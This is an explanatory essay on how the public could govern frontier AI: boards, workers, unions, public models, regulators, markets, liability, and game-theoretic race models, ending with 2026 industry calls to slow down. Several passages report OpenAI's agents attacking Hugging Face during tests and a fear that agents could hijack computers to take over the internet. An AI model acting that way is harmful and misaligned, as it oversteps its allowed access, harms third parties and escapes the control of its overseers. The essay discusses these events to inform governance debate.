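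The episode is weaker evidence about what would happen if a board acted over a dangerous model, because the same review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to a dispute over safety. A board that had explained, with evidence, why a particular model might kill people would probably have kept more of its staff.

Even so, the safety committee's two delays do not show that the problem is solved. A short delay costs a company relatively little. Cancelling a model it had spent billions on would threaten the value of staff and investors' shares, as the dismissal did, and they might again refuse to accept it. The 2025 agreement gives the committee a clearer right to stop a release, which a state official could defend in court, but it does not oblige anyone to keep working for OpenAI or investing in it.

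### What workers have won

Staff who can restore a chief executive could also slow a company down. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better ones.

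The 2026 letter showed that many people who know the technology well want the means to slow it, and several company heads backed a slowdown that autumn. But the letter did not oblige any company or government to act. OpenAI's staff had more leverage in 2023 because nearly all of them threatened to leave. The letter's signatories worked for several companies and asked for something no employer could provide alone.

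Google's employees had won a clearer victory in 2018. Thousands of them protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons. But the promise was company policy, not a contract with the staff, and Google dropped it in 2025.

Workers can also help outsiders by telling them what is happening inside the companies. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI ended the practice after the news site Vox reported it. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help, since they mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and building a dangerous model may not be illegal.

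California's SB 53 partly fills this gap. It forbids developers of frontier models to punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, whether they report it to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a responsible manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for internal reports. But this part of the law covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers the same danger has less protection.

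The protection also depends on someone noticing the danger. OpenAI's staff saw the agents' messages in May 2026 but did not understand their significance, so a whistleblower would have had nothing to report. A report informs the attorney general of a danger but grants no new power to stop the work.

Cohen and Suzor suggest giving some employees a formal role in the decision to release a model. They point to drug manufacturing, where a production manager who wants to overrule a quality controller's adverse finding may need the chief executive's signature. An AI company could treat its safety testers the same way. The chief executive could still release the model, but would have to take personal responsibility for overruling the testers, and investigators would know whom to question.

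Unions could in principle put such arrangements into a contract. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that about 300 Google DeepMind staff in London were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union, partly because Google had dropped its promise on weapons. In the United States, the Alphabet Workers Union has organised Google employees since 2021, but it campaigns for most of them without the legal right to bargain on their behalf.

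Video-game workers at ZeniMax, which Microsoft owns, do have that right. In 2023 they agreed to terms that require the company to tell the union when AI may affect members' work and to negotiate if asked. The terms apply to ZeniMax's use of AI in making games, not to the models Microsoft develops.

American labour law makes it difficult for a union to go much further. An employer must bargain over pay, hours and working conditions, but generally not over which products it makes. A union can raise other subjects, but it cannot lawfully hold up an agreement by insisting on them. A union could therefore demand protection for members whom a model might replace much more easily than it could demand a say in whether the company trains one.

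Hollywood's writers used this right well in 2023. The Writers Guild of America, which represented about 11,500 of them, struck for 148 days. Under the resulting contract, studios could not count AI-generated text as source material, which might have reduced a writer's credit and pay. They also could not require writers to use AI, and had to tell writers when material they gave them was AI-generated. The guild reserved the right to argue that training AI on its members' scripts was unlawful, but it did not win a ban on such training.

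The writers won enforceable rights because the studios could not make most of their programmes without them. But those rights bind the writers' employers, and most companies that develop AI models were not parties to the contract. The contract also expired in May 2026, so the guild has to defend its terms in each new round of bargaining.

Employees of AI companies outnumber the directors and have more varied views, but they are still a small part of the public, and many own shares that lose value if their company falls behind. In 2018 Google's workers stopped a project, and in 2023 OpenAI's workers defeated the board that was meant to restrain the company. How workers use their power depends on their own aims, which the public has no formal way to influence.

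### Publicly owned AI

Governments could also build AI themselves. In *From risk to revolution*, Krasodomski (2023) argues that governments used to lead in technology but have lost much of their expertise, so company boards now make decisions that affect citizens. He wants public institutions to design and run AI systems, with countries sharing the cost as they do at CERN, the European physics laboratory. When he wrote, Britain had promised £900 million for computing power, and a US bill proposed giving academics and start-ups access to computers and data.

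Switzerland has produced a public language model as well as paying for computers. Two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre trained the model, Apertus, on a public supercomputer and released it in September 2025. They published its weights, its training methods and the means to reconstruct its training data. Outsiders can therefore study how Apertus came to behave as it does, which they cannot do with the leading companies' models.

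Apertus was well behind the frontier when it appeared. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters, another name for weights, and learned from about 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Meta had released a model of the same size, trained on roughly the same amount of text, nearly a year and a half earlier. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per parameter for each token:

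6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations

Epoch AI estimates the figure for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵. By that estimate, Apertus used less than a third of the computing power of a model two and a half years older. Computing power is an imperfect guide to how capable a model is, since developers have learned to train better models with less of it, but the gap between Apertus and the companies' newest models in 2025 was far wider.

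A public model that far behind can still be useful to schools, courts and public offices, which could use it without depending on a foreign company. Building it can also teach public employees how these systems work, and a regulator needs people with that knowledge to judge what companies tell it. But a public model does not restrain the companies, because OpenAI can train its next model whatever Switzerland builds. The Swiss public has limited control even over Apertus, because nobody can recall the published weights.

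To control frontier AI by owning it, governments would have to buy a leading company or build a competitor, and then restrict the others. CERN spends more than a billion Swiss francs a year, so a group of countries could probably afford to train one very large model. Keeping up as the companies added computing power would be harder.

Public ownership would also give control to ministers and officials first, and to voters only if those ministers and officials had to answer to them. The US government owned the atomic bomb project in the Second World War, yet most members of Congress and nearly all voters did not know it existed until the bombing of Hiroshima. A legislature that openly funds an AI project has more power over it, because it can refuse the next year's money unless the project meets its conditions, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic can raise money from investors.

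## The view that elected governments and markets are enough

Some people who want AI governed well think the public needs no new means of control over it. Some political philosophers want democracies to govern AI through their existing legislatures, agencies and courts. Investors and free-market advocates put more trust in markets, and argue that people already control AI through what they buy, use and build. The two groups may disagree about policies such as a strong federal AI agency, which could suit the philosophers but would alarm most of the investors.

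### Himmelreich's five objections

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, the philosopher Himmelreich (2022) accepts that democracies should have authority over AI, but opposes the call for more people to take part in more decisions about it, from design to deployment.

Himmelreich thinks this call rests on weak grounds. Power needs democratic approval if, for example, it is coercive or has pervasive effects on people's lives. A tax office has that kind of power, so it needs a basis in laws passed by an elected legislature. He argues that AI never has such effects by itself, because it is always part of an institution that already has the power. If voters' representatives have authorised the tax office, its software needs no separate approval.

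Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, reply that some institutions have power only because of their algorithms. Without its algorithms, a search engine or social network could not shape what millions of people read. Himmelreich's argument also fits frontier AI badly. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during tests in 2026, no institution had given them any power over Hugging Face.

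Himmelreich also objects that new forms of participation are redundant because they overlap with existing government. Ordinary elections have begun to deal with AI. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (Huddleston and Gardner, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, discusses AI questions that were on the ballot in November 2026 and what the results mean for policy.

Wielinga and Buijsman answer that laws leave many important choices open. For example, a law that allows generative AI only if its output is marked as artificial would not mean voters had decided that companies may replace translators with AI. In Dutch municipalities, civil servants have often chosen to develop algorithms without a policy decision by elected politicians. But Wielinga and Buijsman concede that if a legitimate law explicitly permits or forbids something, no further democratic process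 is needed in principle.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about what should happen where no law applies. Activities that no law covers are normally allowed, and nobody thinks the public should vote on every new piece of software. Wielinga and Buijsman want more democracy only where a system dominates people, meaning that it lets others determine the conditions of their lives without giving them any control in return. Training a frontier model could meet that test. No US official has a general power to forbid such training, so a new democratic process at this stage would duplicate little existing control.

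Participation also takes time and money. Himmelreich points out that the people AI is most likely to treat unjustly have the least time, money and freedom to organise, which "taints the democratic process". Staff at commercial AI labs interviewed for *Going public* (2023) also called participation expensive, and worried about exploiting those who took part. Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying participants, and asking them to help govern systems, which takes less work than designing them.

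Cost is a strong objection to consulting people about every algorithm but a weak one to consulting them about a few frontier models. Paying 1,000 people $50 an hour for 40 hours would cost $2 million. If staff and travel doubled that, the total would be 0.4 per cent of the $1 billion it can cost to train one model.

Himmelreich also calls participation "morally myopic", because it misses problems the public overlooks and creates moral problems of its own. For example, parents asked about a school's chatbot would probably raise cheating, but might not think of the low-paid workers who labelled its training data. Wielinga and Buijsman want participatory processes to deliberately represent overlooked groups and not to settle everything by majority vote. That would help groups who can attend, but not future generations. Elected legislatures are similarly short-sighted, though, so this is hardly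 a reason to prefer them.

Finally, Himmelreich thinks participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that lead people to demand it. If hiring software discriminates against women, inviting more people to meetings may not fix it. Wielinga and Buijsman think a process that represented the affected groups and gave their views real weight would probably help, but they admit other remedies may work better. Data & Society's *Democratizing AI* cites evidence from several other fields that public participation has improved projects or led to the rejection of unwanted ones.

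Wielinga and Buijsman's main reply is that being heard matters even if the outcome stays the same. They cite a 2019 experiment by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, in which groups used an algorithm to divide goods among themselves. People did not think the algorithm fairer after learning how it worked, but they did when they could discuss and change the result, even though 80 per cent of the groups changed nothing. In this small case, understanding the algorithm did not make up for a lack of control over its results. Unlike participants in the AI companies' consultations, the groups had real power to change the result.

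### Whether to build a system at all

In a 2020 *Boston Review* essay, the philosophers Annette Zimmermann, Elena Di Rosa and Hochan Kim argued that society as a whole should be able to decide whether to use AI in a given field before anyone asks how to make it fair. Downes, in *Technology Can't Fix Algorithmic Injustice*, quotes their complaint that only technology industry employees now get to ask whether to use it. If they are right, Himmelreich's objections about cost and remedies come too late, because they mostly concern improving systems that someone has already chosen to build.

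In *How to really democratize AI*, Zimmermann gives the example of Germany, where police in several states use software from the American company Palantir under bland names, such as HessenData in Hesse and VeRA in Bavaria. Elected governments bought the software, but Zimmermann thinks there has been too little debate about whether citizens want a foreign company involved in their security, partly because the names hide where the software comes from.

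Existing institutions did eventually act in this case. In 2023 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that Hesse's legal basis for such data analysis was unconstitutional, and the state had to rewrite its law. But Hesse's police had already been using the software for years, and they kept it. The court could limit how they used it, but ruled too late to influence whether they adopted it.

Zimmermann's proposed remedy in that essay is fairly close to Himmelreich's position. Journalists and activists would expose such deals before governments sign them, and would press for public input. *Democratizing AI* (Zimmermann, 2026) goes further and calls for public ownership and institutional reform. *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) reduces the sceptics' case to eight plausible but mistaken arguments, though it accepts that democratising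 AI may have drawbacks.

Public agencies don't need a new institution to ask whether they should use AI. *To AI or Not to AI* (2025), a guide to that decision from the Center for Democracy and Technology, first recommends that an agency identify the problems that matter most to it and the people it serves. A company deciding whether to train a frontier model has no comparable duty to the people the model might harm.

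### A more democratic administration

Himmelreich would democratise AI by making the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. After the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic in June 2026, that might mean Congress requiring the department to publish its criteria, give reasons for each order and submit to review by another agency. These changes would meet most complaints about how the department acted, without anyone having to convene an assembly. But better procedures help only where an agency already has authority.

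*Democratizing AI in public administration* (2025) argues for involving citizens directly inside public agencies and calls for "maximum feasible participation". The phrase comes from a US anti-poverty law of 1964, which required local programmes to involve the poor residents they served. Many mayors objected to federal money going to groups they did not control, and in 1967 Congress let local governments take charge of the programmes. Participation inside an agency can therefore give people some power, but elected politicians can take it away.

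### The case for expert regulators

Most people cannot evaluate a drug or judge whether an aircraft is safe. Instead, voters elect a legislature, which sets a goal and gives experts the authority to pursue it. Supporters of this approach to AI think the public does not need to understand how a model works or take part in decisions about particular models.

The best-known success came from Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA. In 1960 a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in the United States. Under the law at the time, a company could sell a new drug unless the agency objected within 60 days. Kelsey found the safety evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, and each request restarted the 60 days. Doctors abroad then discovered that thalidomide caused severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application. More than 10,000 affected children were born worldwide, but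 very few in the United States. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a drug worked and to wait for the agency's approval before selling it.

Kelsey was able to block thalidomide because an elected Congress had given her agency a binding right to decide. Her decision did not depend on public opinion, and few Americans had heard of the drug at the time. Experts on frontier AI could do similar work, but no American regulator has a comparable right to keep a model off the market until its developer has shown that it is safe.

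Such a right has drawbacks. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 law had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year, with little benefit. Other economists replied that the number had started to fall before the law and had also fallen in other countries. The law probably caused some of the decline, though, and patients who die waiting for a drug are harder to notice than those injured by one.

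AI would also be harder to test than a drug. If a drug harms 1 in 1,000 patients in a large trial, it will probably harm a similar share after approval. A frontier model may behave differently once people give it new tools or tasks, and researchers do not agree on which tests would show it is safe. An AI regulator would therefore need more discretion than the FDA has, so it would matter more who influences it.

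### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation because it can keep out competitors. American aviation has had both this kind of capture and another, in which the regulator becomes too lenient.

The Civil Aeronautics Board used to decide which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications from companies to start scheduled domestic services and approved none. This protected established airlines from new rivals and raised fares for passengers. Congress ended this system with a law passed in 1978.

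A separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, regulates safety. It has long relied on manufacturers' employees to do much of the work of certifying aircraft, because they know the designs best. Boeing's staff did much of this work on the 737 MAX, and the agency did not fully understand a new flight-control system that could push the aircraft's nose down. Two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Even so, US airlines went almost sixteen years without a major fatal crash before January 2025, so a regulator can depend heavily on an industry and still do a lot of good.

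Critics of the AI companies disagree about which form of capture to fear. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and proposed a plan to regulate the industry. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) highlights a demand that companies stop asking for exemptions from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". Competitors who agree to limit what they produce may break that law, but the cartel charge applies better to a private agreement among AI companies than to a limit Congress imposes on all of them.

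Critics on the left worry more that the companies would write lenient rules for themselves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company is winning the commercial race. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) also wants regulation but would not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

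The risk of capture is a reason to design a regulator carefully rather than do without one. Exempting small companies makes rules less likely to protect large ones from competition. California's SB 53, for instance, reserves its strictest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It can also help to bar regulators from taking industry jobs soon after they leave office, and to pay them enough to stay. If officials still depend on companies for information, Himmelreich's democratic administration would also need some of the contestability that Cohen and Suzor call for.

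### Control by buying, using and building

Free-market advocates doubt that even an honest regulator would know which AI people want. Customers can show what they want by buying a product or refusing to. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's "AI czar" and still advises him, holds that developers are responsible for the safety of what they make. In an interview reported in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic". *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that he also told companies that wanted a slowdown that they didn't need the government's permission.

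Huddleston has argued for regulating AI as lightly as the US government regulated the early internet. On this view, existing laws against fraud and discrimination already apply to AI, and lawmakers should add rules only for harms those laws miss. Requiring permission in advance would delay useful products, and established companies could afford the lawyers more easily than start-ups could.

A liberal argument also supports leaving decisions to individuals. Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, criticises "homogenizing democracy", which looks for the majority's true values and then imposes them on everyone else. For example, a majority that dislikes AI companions or erotic fiction might vote to deny them to adults who want them. This is a good reason to let people decide on private uses for themselves, but it does not apply to a model that could help a stranger make a weapon,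 because the stranger's victims have not chosen that use.

Customers have influence over AI products. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users objected, some because they had become attached to it, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. A regulator would probably not have acted as quickly. But critics thought the model these customers wanted back was too flattering, and customers do not always want what is safest for them.

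Defenders of open-weight models add that people can control AI by running and changing it themselves. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued in 2024 that open models would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. Open models do protect users from their developers. A hospital with its own copy of a model can keep patients' records on its own computers and adapt the model to its needs, and the developer cannot withdraw the model or raise its price.

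But users can build only on what a developer chooses to publish, and in 2025 Zuckerberg said that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) objects more broadly that small, specialised systems might be open to democratic control, but large ones take too much money, energy and organisation to build. It compares large AI systems to nuclear power, which only powerful institutions can run. The comparison is about right for training frontier models but too strong for using large models, since many companies and universities can run open ones.

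Open weights also give control to each user separately, so one user can remove a model's safeguards even if every other user wants them kept. Open models therefore protect people well from AI companies but offer little protection from other users.

### The argument from China

Leading the Future, the super PAC that opposed Alex Bores, says that state laws such as his RAISE Act would slow American progress and help China win the race for AI leadership. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, says such groups aim to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who promote them. Sacks helped write the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*. The industry is divided, though, and Bond and McDaniel (2026), in *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI*, attribute the heavy midterm spending to its competing visions.

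Proponents argue that the country with the best AI will gain a large military and economic advantage, and that the American lead is small. They conclude that public control, by slowing American companies but not Chinese ones, would hand the advantage to a government that gives its own citizens far less say.

How much a law slows companies depends on what it requires. The RAISE Act mostly requires disclosure, which costs very little compared with training a model. A long ban on training would slow companies much more. Chinese companies also face rules, including security assessments.

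Zimmermann objects to the idea of an AI arms race because it lets companies claim that only they have the knowledge and speed to win it for everyone. Zimmermann wants European officials to question whether they need to copy OpenAI or Google. That is reasonable advice for choosing what kind of AI to develop, but it doesn't show that a country could safely ignore a rival's military AI.

More importantly, the argument from competition with China does not support leaving AI to the market. If AI will decide the military balance between the United States and China, the American government has a strong reason to control who builds it and who gets it, as it did with nuclear weapons. The Commerce Department cited national security when it restricted Anthropic's models. Competition is an argument against the United States slowing down alone, and voters may find it convincing, but it does not justify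 letting company leaders decide how much risk of an accident to accept in order to stay ahead.

### Harm to people who bought nothing

Customers' choices can influence a product's price, privacy and behavior toward users, and whether its maker survives, but they have much less effect on harms to other people. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025) describes the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, as concerned with who controlled the technology and how it affected people. Buying cheaper stockings was sensible for shoppers, but framework knitters could not protect their living by refusing to buy them.

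Suppose a company can release a new model to 10 million customers, each of whom would gain $200 more than they pay. The company would make $3 billion. The release would also carry a 1 per cent chance of an accident that does $1 trillion of damage, spread evenly over the world's 8 billion people.

The customers gain $2 billion in total and the company gains $3 billion, but the expected damage is $10 billion, so the release does more harm than good. Each customer buys anyway, because each gains $200 and bears only $1.25 of the expected damage. Someone who refuses on principle loses the $200 and faces almost the same risk. People who were never customers also bear the risk, but they have no purchase to refuse.

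Noorman and Swierstra's *Democratizing AI from a Sociotechnical Perspective* starts with people in this position and concludes that everyone a technology affects should have a say in the values built into it. Sacks instead thinks AI companies should be disciplined by product liability rather than a system of approvals, according to Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026). If companies had to pay for the damage they cause, they would have a reason to prevent it.

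In the example, liability works only if the company can pay:

| | Company's gain | Expected bill for damage | Does it release the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $3 billion | $0 | Yes |
| Full liability, and it can pay | $3 billion | $10 billion | No |
| Full liability, but it is worth only $200 billion | $3 billion | $2 billion | Yes |

A company cannot pay more in damages than it owns, so the threat of lawsuits deters it least from the largest disasters. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed compulsory insurance, which would give insurers a reason to inspect companies before an accident. He has also proposed extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. But insurers could not cover the worst outcomes either, and lawsuits would be impossible after human extinction.

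Europe is about to try a version of what Sacks recommends. From 9 December 2026, new EU rules make producers strictly liable for defective software, including AI. An injured person does not have to be a customer or prove that the producer was careless. The rules do not cover someone who only loses a job, and they exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. In most cases a producer can also avoid liability by showing that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, which may often be true of defects in frontier models.

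Sacks and Himmelreich therefore both accept that someone must answer for harms to third parties. Himmelreich would have officials answer under democratic authority, while Sacks would have companies answer in court. Either way, a public authority has to decide which harms count and who is responsible for them, because customers and companies cannot settle that between themselves.

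## Does agreement about the danger lead to restraint?

Segerie's belief funnel assumes that people with power over AI will restrain it once they believe it is dangerous. The heads of the leading AI companies are a good test of this because they already have that power, and by autumn 2026 several had publicly called for slower development. Simple game theory explains why their agreement about the danger might not lead to restraint.

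### A race between two labs

Suppose two labs must each choose between racing to build a more powerful model and waiting until they can build it more safely.

If both labs wait, each gains 6. If one races alone, it gains 10 and the other gains nothing, but with probability *q* a disaster cancels the gains and each lab loses 20. If both race, each gains 5, and the probability of disaster rises to *q* + 0.05.

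A lab that races alone therefore expects 10(1 − *q*) − 20*q*, which is 10 − 30*q*. The lab that waited would still suffer in a disaster, so it expects −20*q*. If both race, each expects 5(0.95 − *q*) − 20(*q* + 0.05), which is 3.75 − 25*q*.

| Lab A's expected payoff | Lab B waits | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A waits | 6 | −20*q* |
| Lab A races | 10 − 30*q* | 3.75 − 25*q* |

If the rival waits, racing is better than waiting when 10 − 30*q* > 6, which means *q* is below 13.3 per cent. If the rival races, racing is better when 3.75 − 25*q* > −20*q*, which means *q* is below 75 per cent.

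**When *q* is below 13.3 per cent**, each lab does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race. At 10 per cent, each expects a payoff of 1.25, though both would have had 6 if neither had raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The labs will race even if they agree exactly on how dangerous racing is and both wish that neither would do it.

Between 13.3 and 75 per cent, the labs are in an assurance game, in which each will hold back if it is confident that the other will too. Without that confidence, both race, even though they believe the same things about the danger as labs that wait.

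Above 75 per cent, racing is the worse choice whatever the other lab does, so a shared belief in the danger is enough to stop the race.

In the assurance game, the higher the risk, the less confident a lab needs to be that its rival will wait. At a *q* of 15 per cent, a lab should wait only if it thinks its rival is at least 86 per cent likely to wait. That threshold falls to 58 per cent at a *q* of 20 per cent, 31 per cent at 30 per cent, and 10 per cent at 50 per cent. So persuading the labs that AI is more dangerous does help, because they can then hold back with less trust in each other.

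Each lab also has to know that the other is worried, and that the other knows it is worried too. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed the employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* partly because he thought it would help "establish common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate.

### What moves the thresholds

The thresholds depend on the payoffs as well as on the risk:

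| Change to the game | Racing pays against a waiting rival when *q* is below | Racing pays against a racing rival when *q* is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 75% |
| A disaster costs each lab 50, not 20 | 6.7% | 45% |
| A lone racer gains 20, not 10 | 35% | 75% |
| Both labs gain 8 by waiting, not 6 | 6.7% | 75% |
| A second racer adds no risk | 13.3% | 100% |
| Any lab that races pays a fine of 4 | Never | Never |

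If a second lab joining the race adds no risk of disaster, a lab that expects its rival to race has no reason to hold back. People who say that someone else will build dangerous AI anyway are assuming that the second lab adds no risk. This assumption is probably too strong, since a second lab can have accidents of its own and push the first to hurry.

A fine of 4 makes waiting the better choice at any risk above zero, even for a lab that doesn't trust its rival. The labs' beliefs about the danger then matter much less, but someone must be able to tell which labs are racing and have the power to fine them.

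The game also assumes the labs compete only once. If they expect to compete over many models, each can threaten to retaliate by racing in future if the other races now. At a *q* of 10 per cent, racing alone brings a lab 7 instead of 6 in the first round, but only 1.25 in each later round. If we ignore the chance that a disaster ends the game, waiting is worthwhile as long as another round is more than about 17 per cent likely. Repeated competition should therefore make restraint easier, unless a lab thinks winning the current round would put it permanently ahead.

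### What the public would choose

The public gains 10 if a lone racer succeeds safely, loses 200 in a disaster, and gains nothing for the time being if both labs wait. Its expected payoff from a lone racer is 10(1 − *q*) − 200*q*, or 10 − 210*q*, so it prefers waiting once *q* is above 4.8 per cent. If the public also benefited later from waiting, it would prefer waiting at even lower risks.

The public has more to lose because it includes everyone the disaster would harm, while a company can lose no more than it owns. The exact ratio is arbitrary, but as long as the public has more to lose than the lab relative to what each gains, the public will want to stop at a lower risk.

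When the risk is between 4.8 and 13.3 per cent, a lab whose rival is waiting wants to race and the public wants it to wait, even though they agree about the risk. At 10 per cent, the lab expects 7 from racing and 6 from waiting, so it races, and the public expects to lose 11. Neither side is mistaken about the risk, so more evidence or explanation would not resolve the conflict. The outcome depends on which of them has the right to decide. This is the clearest argument that correct beliefs are not enough, because it holds even if everyone involved is perfectly informed.

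The labs would also be better off if something forced both of them to wait. In this range, the public and the labs could support the same binding rule, even though each lab would break a voluntary one. Below 4.8 per cent, both labs would still like an agreement to wait, but the public would rather one of them went ahead. An agreement to slow down would then deserve the charge that it is a cartel.

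### Why more information can make a race more dangerous

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race between *n* teams to build AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

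A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*ne*), or 1 if that is lower. More teams or more enmity can therefore lead to less care. If *μ* is 2 and *e* is 1, two teams would take full precautions, but four would take only half, and the chance of disaster would rise from zero to 50 per cent. Halving the enmity between the four teams would bring it back to zero.

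The surprising result concerns what the teams know about one another. With two teams and the same values of *μ* and *e*, the model's equations give these risks:

| What each team knows | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% |

When both capabilities are known, a team that is slightly behind drops all its precautions because it has nothing to lose. The leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. If the capabilities are 1.5 and 1.4, the leader can choose a safety level of only 0.1 without falling behind, which leaves a 90 per cent chance of disaster. A leader that knows it is far ahead can take full precautions, but in this example it would have done so even without knowing.

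In this model, the risk is always lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. Knowing both can be the most dangerous condition, but with less enmity between teams it can be safer than knowing only their own.

All the teams in the model know exactly how the danger depends on their precautions, so their recklessness doesn't come from ignorance of the risk. Knowing how close the race is makes things worse. Real AI companies know a lot about this because they can test one another's released models. They can also negotiate and ask governments for rules, neither of which the model allows.

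### The calls to slow down in 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which alarmed him. He feared that within six to twelve months, more capable agents with similar faults could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the whole internet.

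Amodei thought that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. By 2026 he thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan did not involve halting training. It had three parts:

- Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they could check whether it kept its safety commitments.
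- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Amodei wrote that the other parts needed coordination across the industry or between countries, and that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

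The plan suits an assurance game, since evaluators inside every company could give each one reason to trust the others. But evaluators at Anthropic only help other companies trust Anthropic, and don't tell Anthropic what its rivals are doing.

The leaders of the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Besides Amodei, they were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. If the problem had been that the people in charge did not know they agreed, that day should have largely solved it.

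On 30 November, Amodei followed with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a law on frontier AI. The law would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators inside companies. It would also set "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement and give the government a role in pacing frontier development.

On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. A lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor the models.

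Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs kept to it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. In the two-lab game, the checker and the penalty would change the labs' behaviour. Without them, the labs learn more about one another's opinions from the proposal but gain little new reason to trust one another.

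If every lab published its perplexity scores, each would know more precisely how close its rivals were. *Racing to the Precipice* suggests that this knowledge could make the race more dangerous if no agreement held the labs back. But an agreement would be hard to enforce without perplexity scores or a similar measure.

VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Google DeepMind also asked for strict limits that day. They conclude that the companies trust neither themselves nor each other in an unregulated race.

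These appeals don't show whether the companies are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, a lab wants a binding rule because it would keep its word but doubts that others would. In a prisoner's dilemma, a lab wants one even though it would itself cheat on a voluntary agreement. Labs in either game would call for regulation in much the same words. The difference would appear only if a company became confident that its rivals were holding back and then had to decide whether to do the same.

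Amodei said in 2025 that there was about a 25 per cent chance of AI going very badly. His figure covered everything that might go wrong with AI, while *q* is the risk from one lab racing when it could have waited, so it is only a very rough guide to *q*. If *q* were 25 per cent, the labs would be in an assurance game, and each would need to be about 42 per cent confident that its rival would wait.

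### What the companies did

At least two companies did slow down. OpenAI halted development in July after the attack on Hugging Face. In August it said it "cannot rule out" that its next model, Astra, had critical cyber capabilities, and it paused some work and slowed the model's development, according to Constantin's *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026). "Critical" is the most serious level in the company's safety framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed its concern to the attack and the early evidence about Astra. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company had moved resources to safety.

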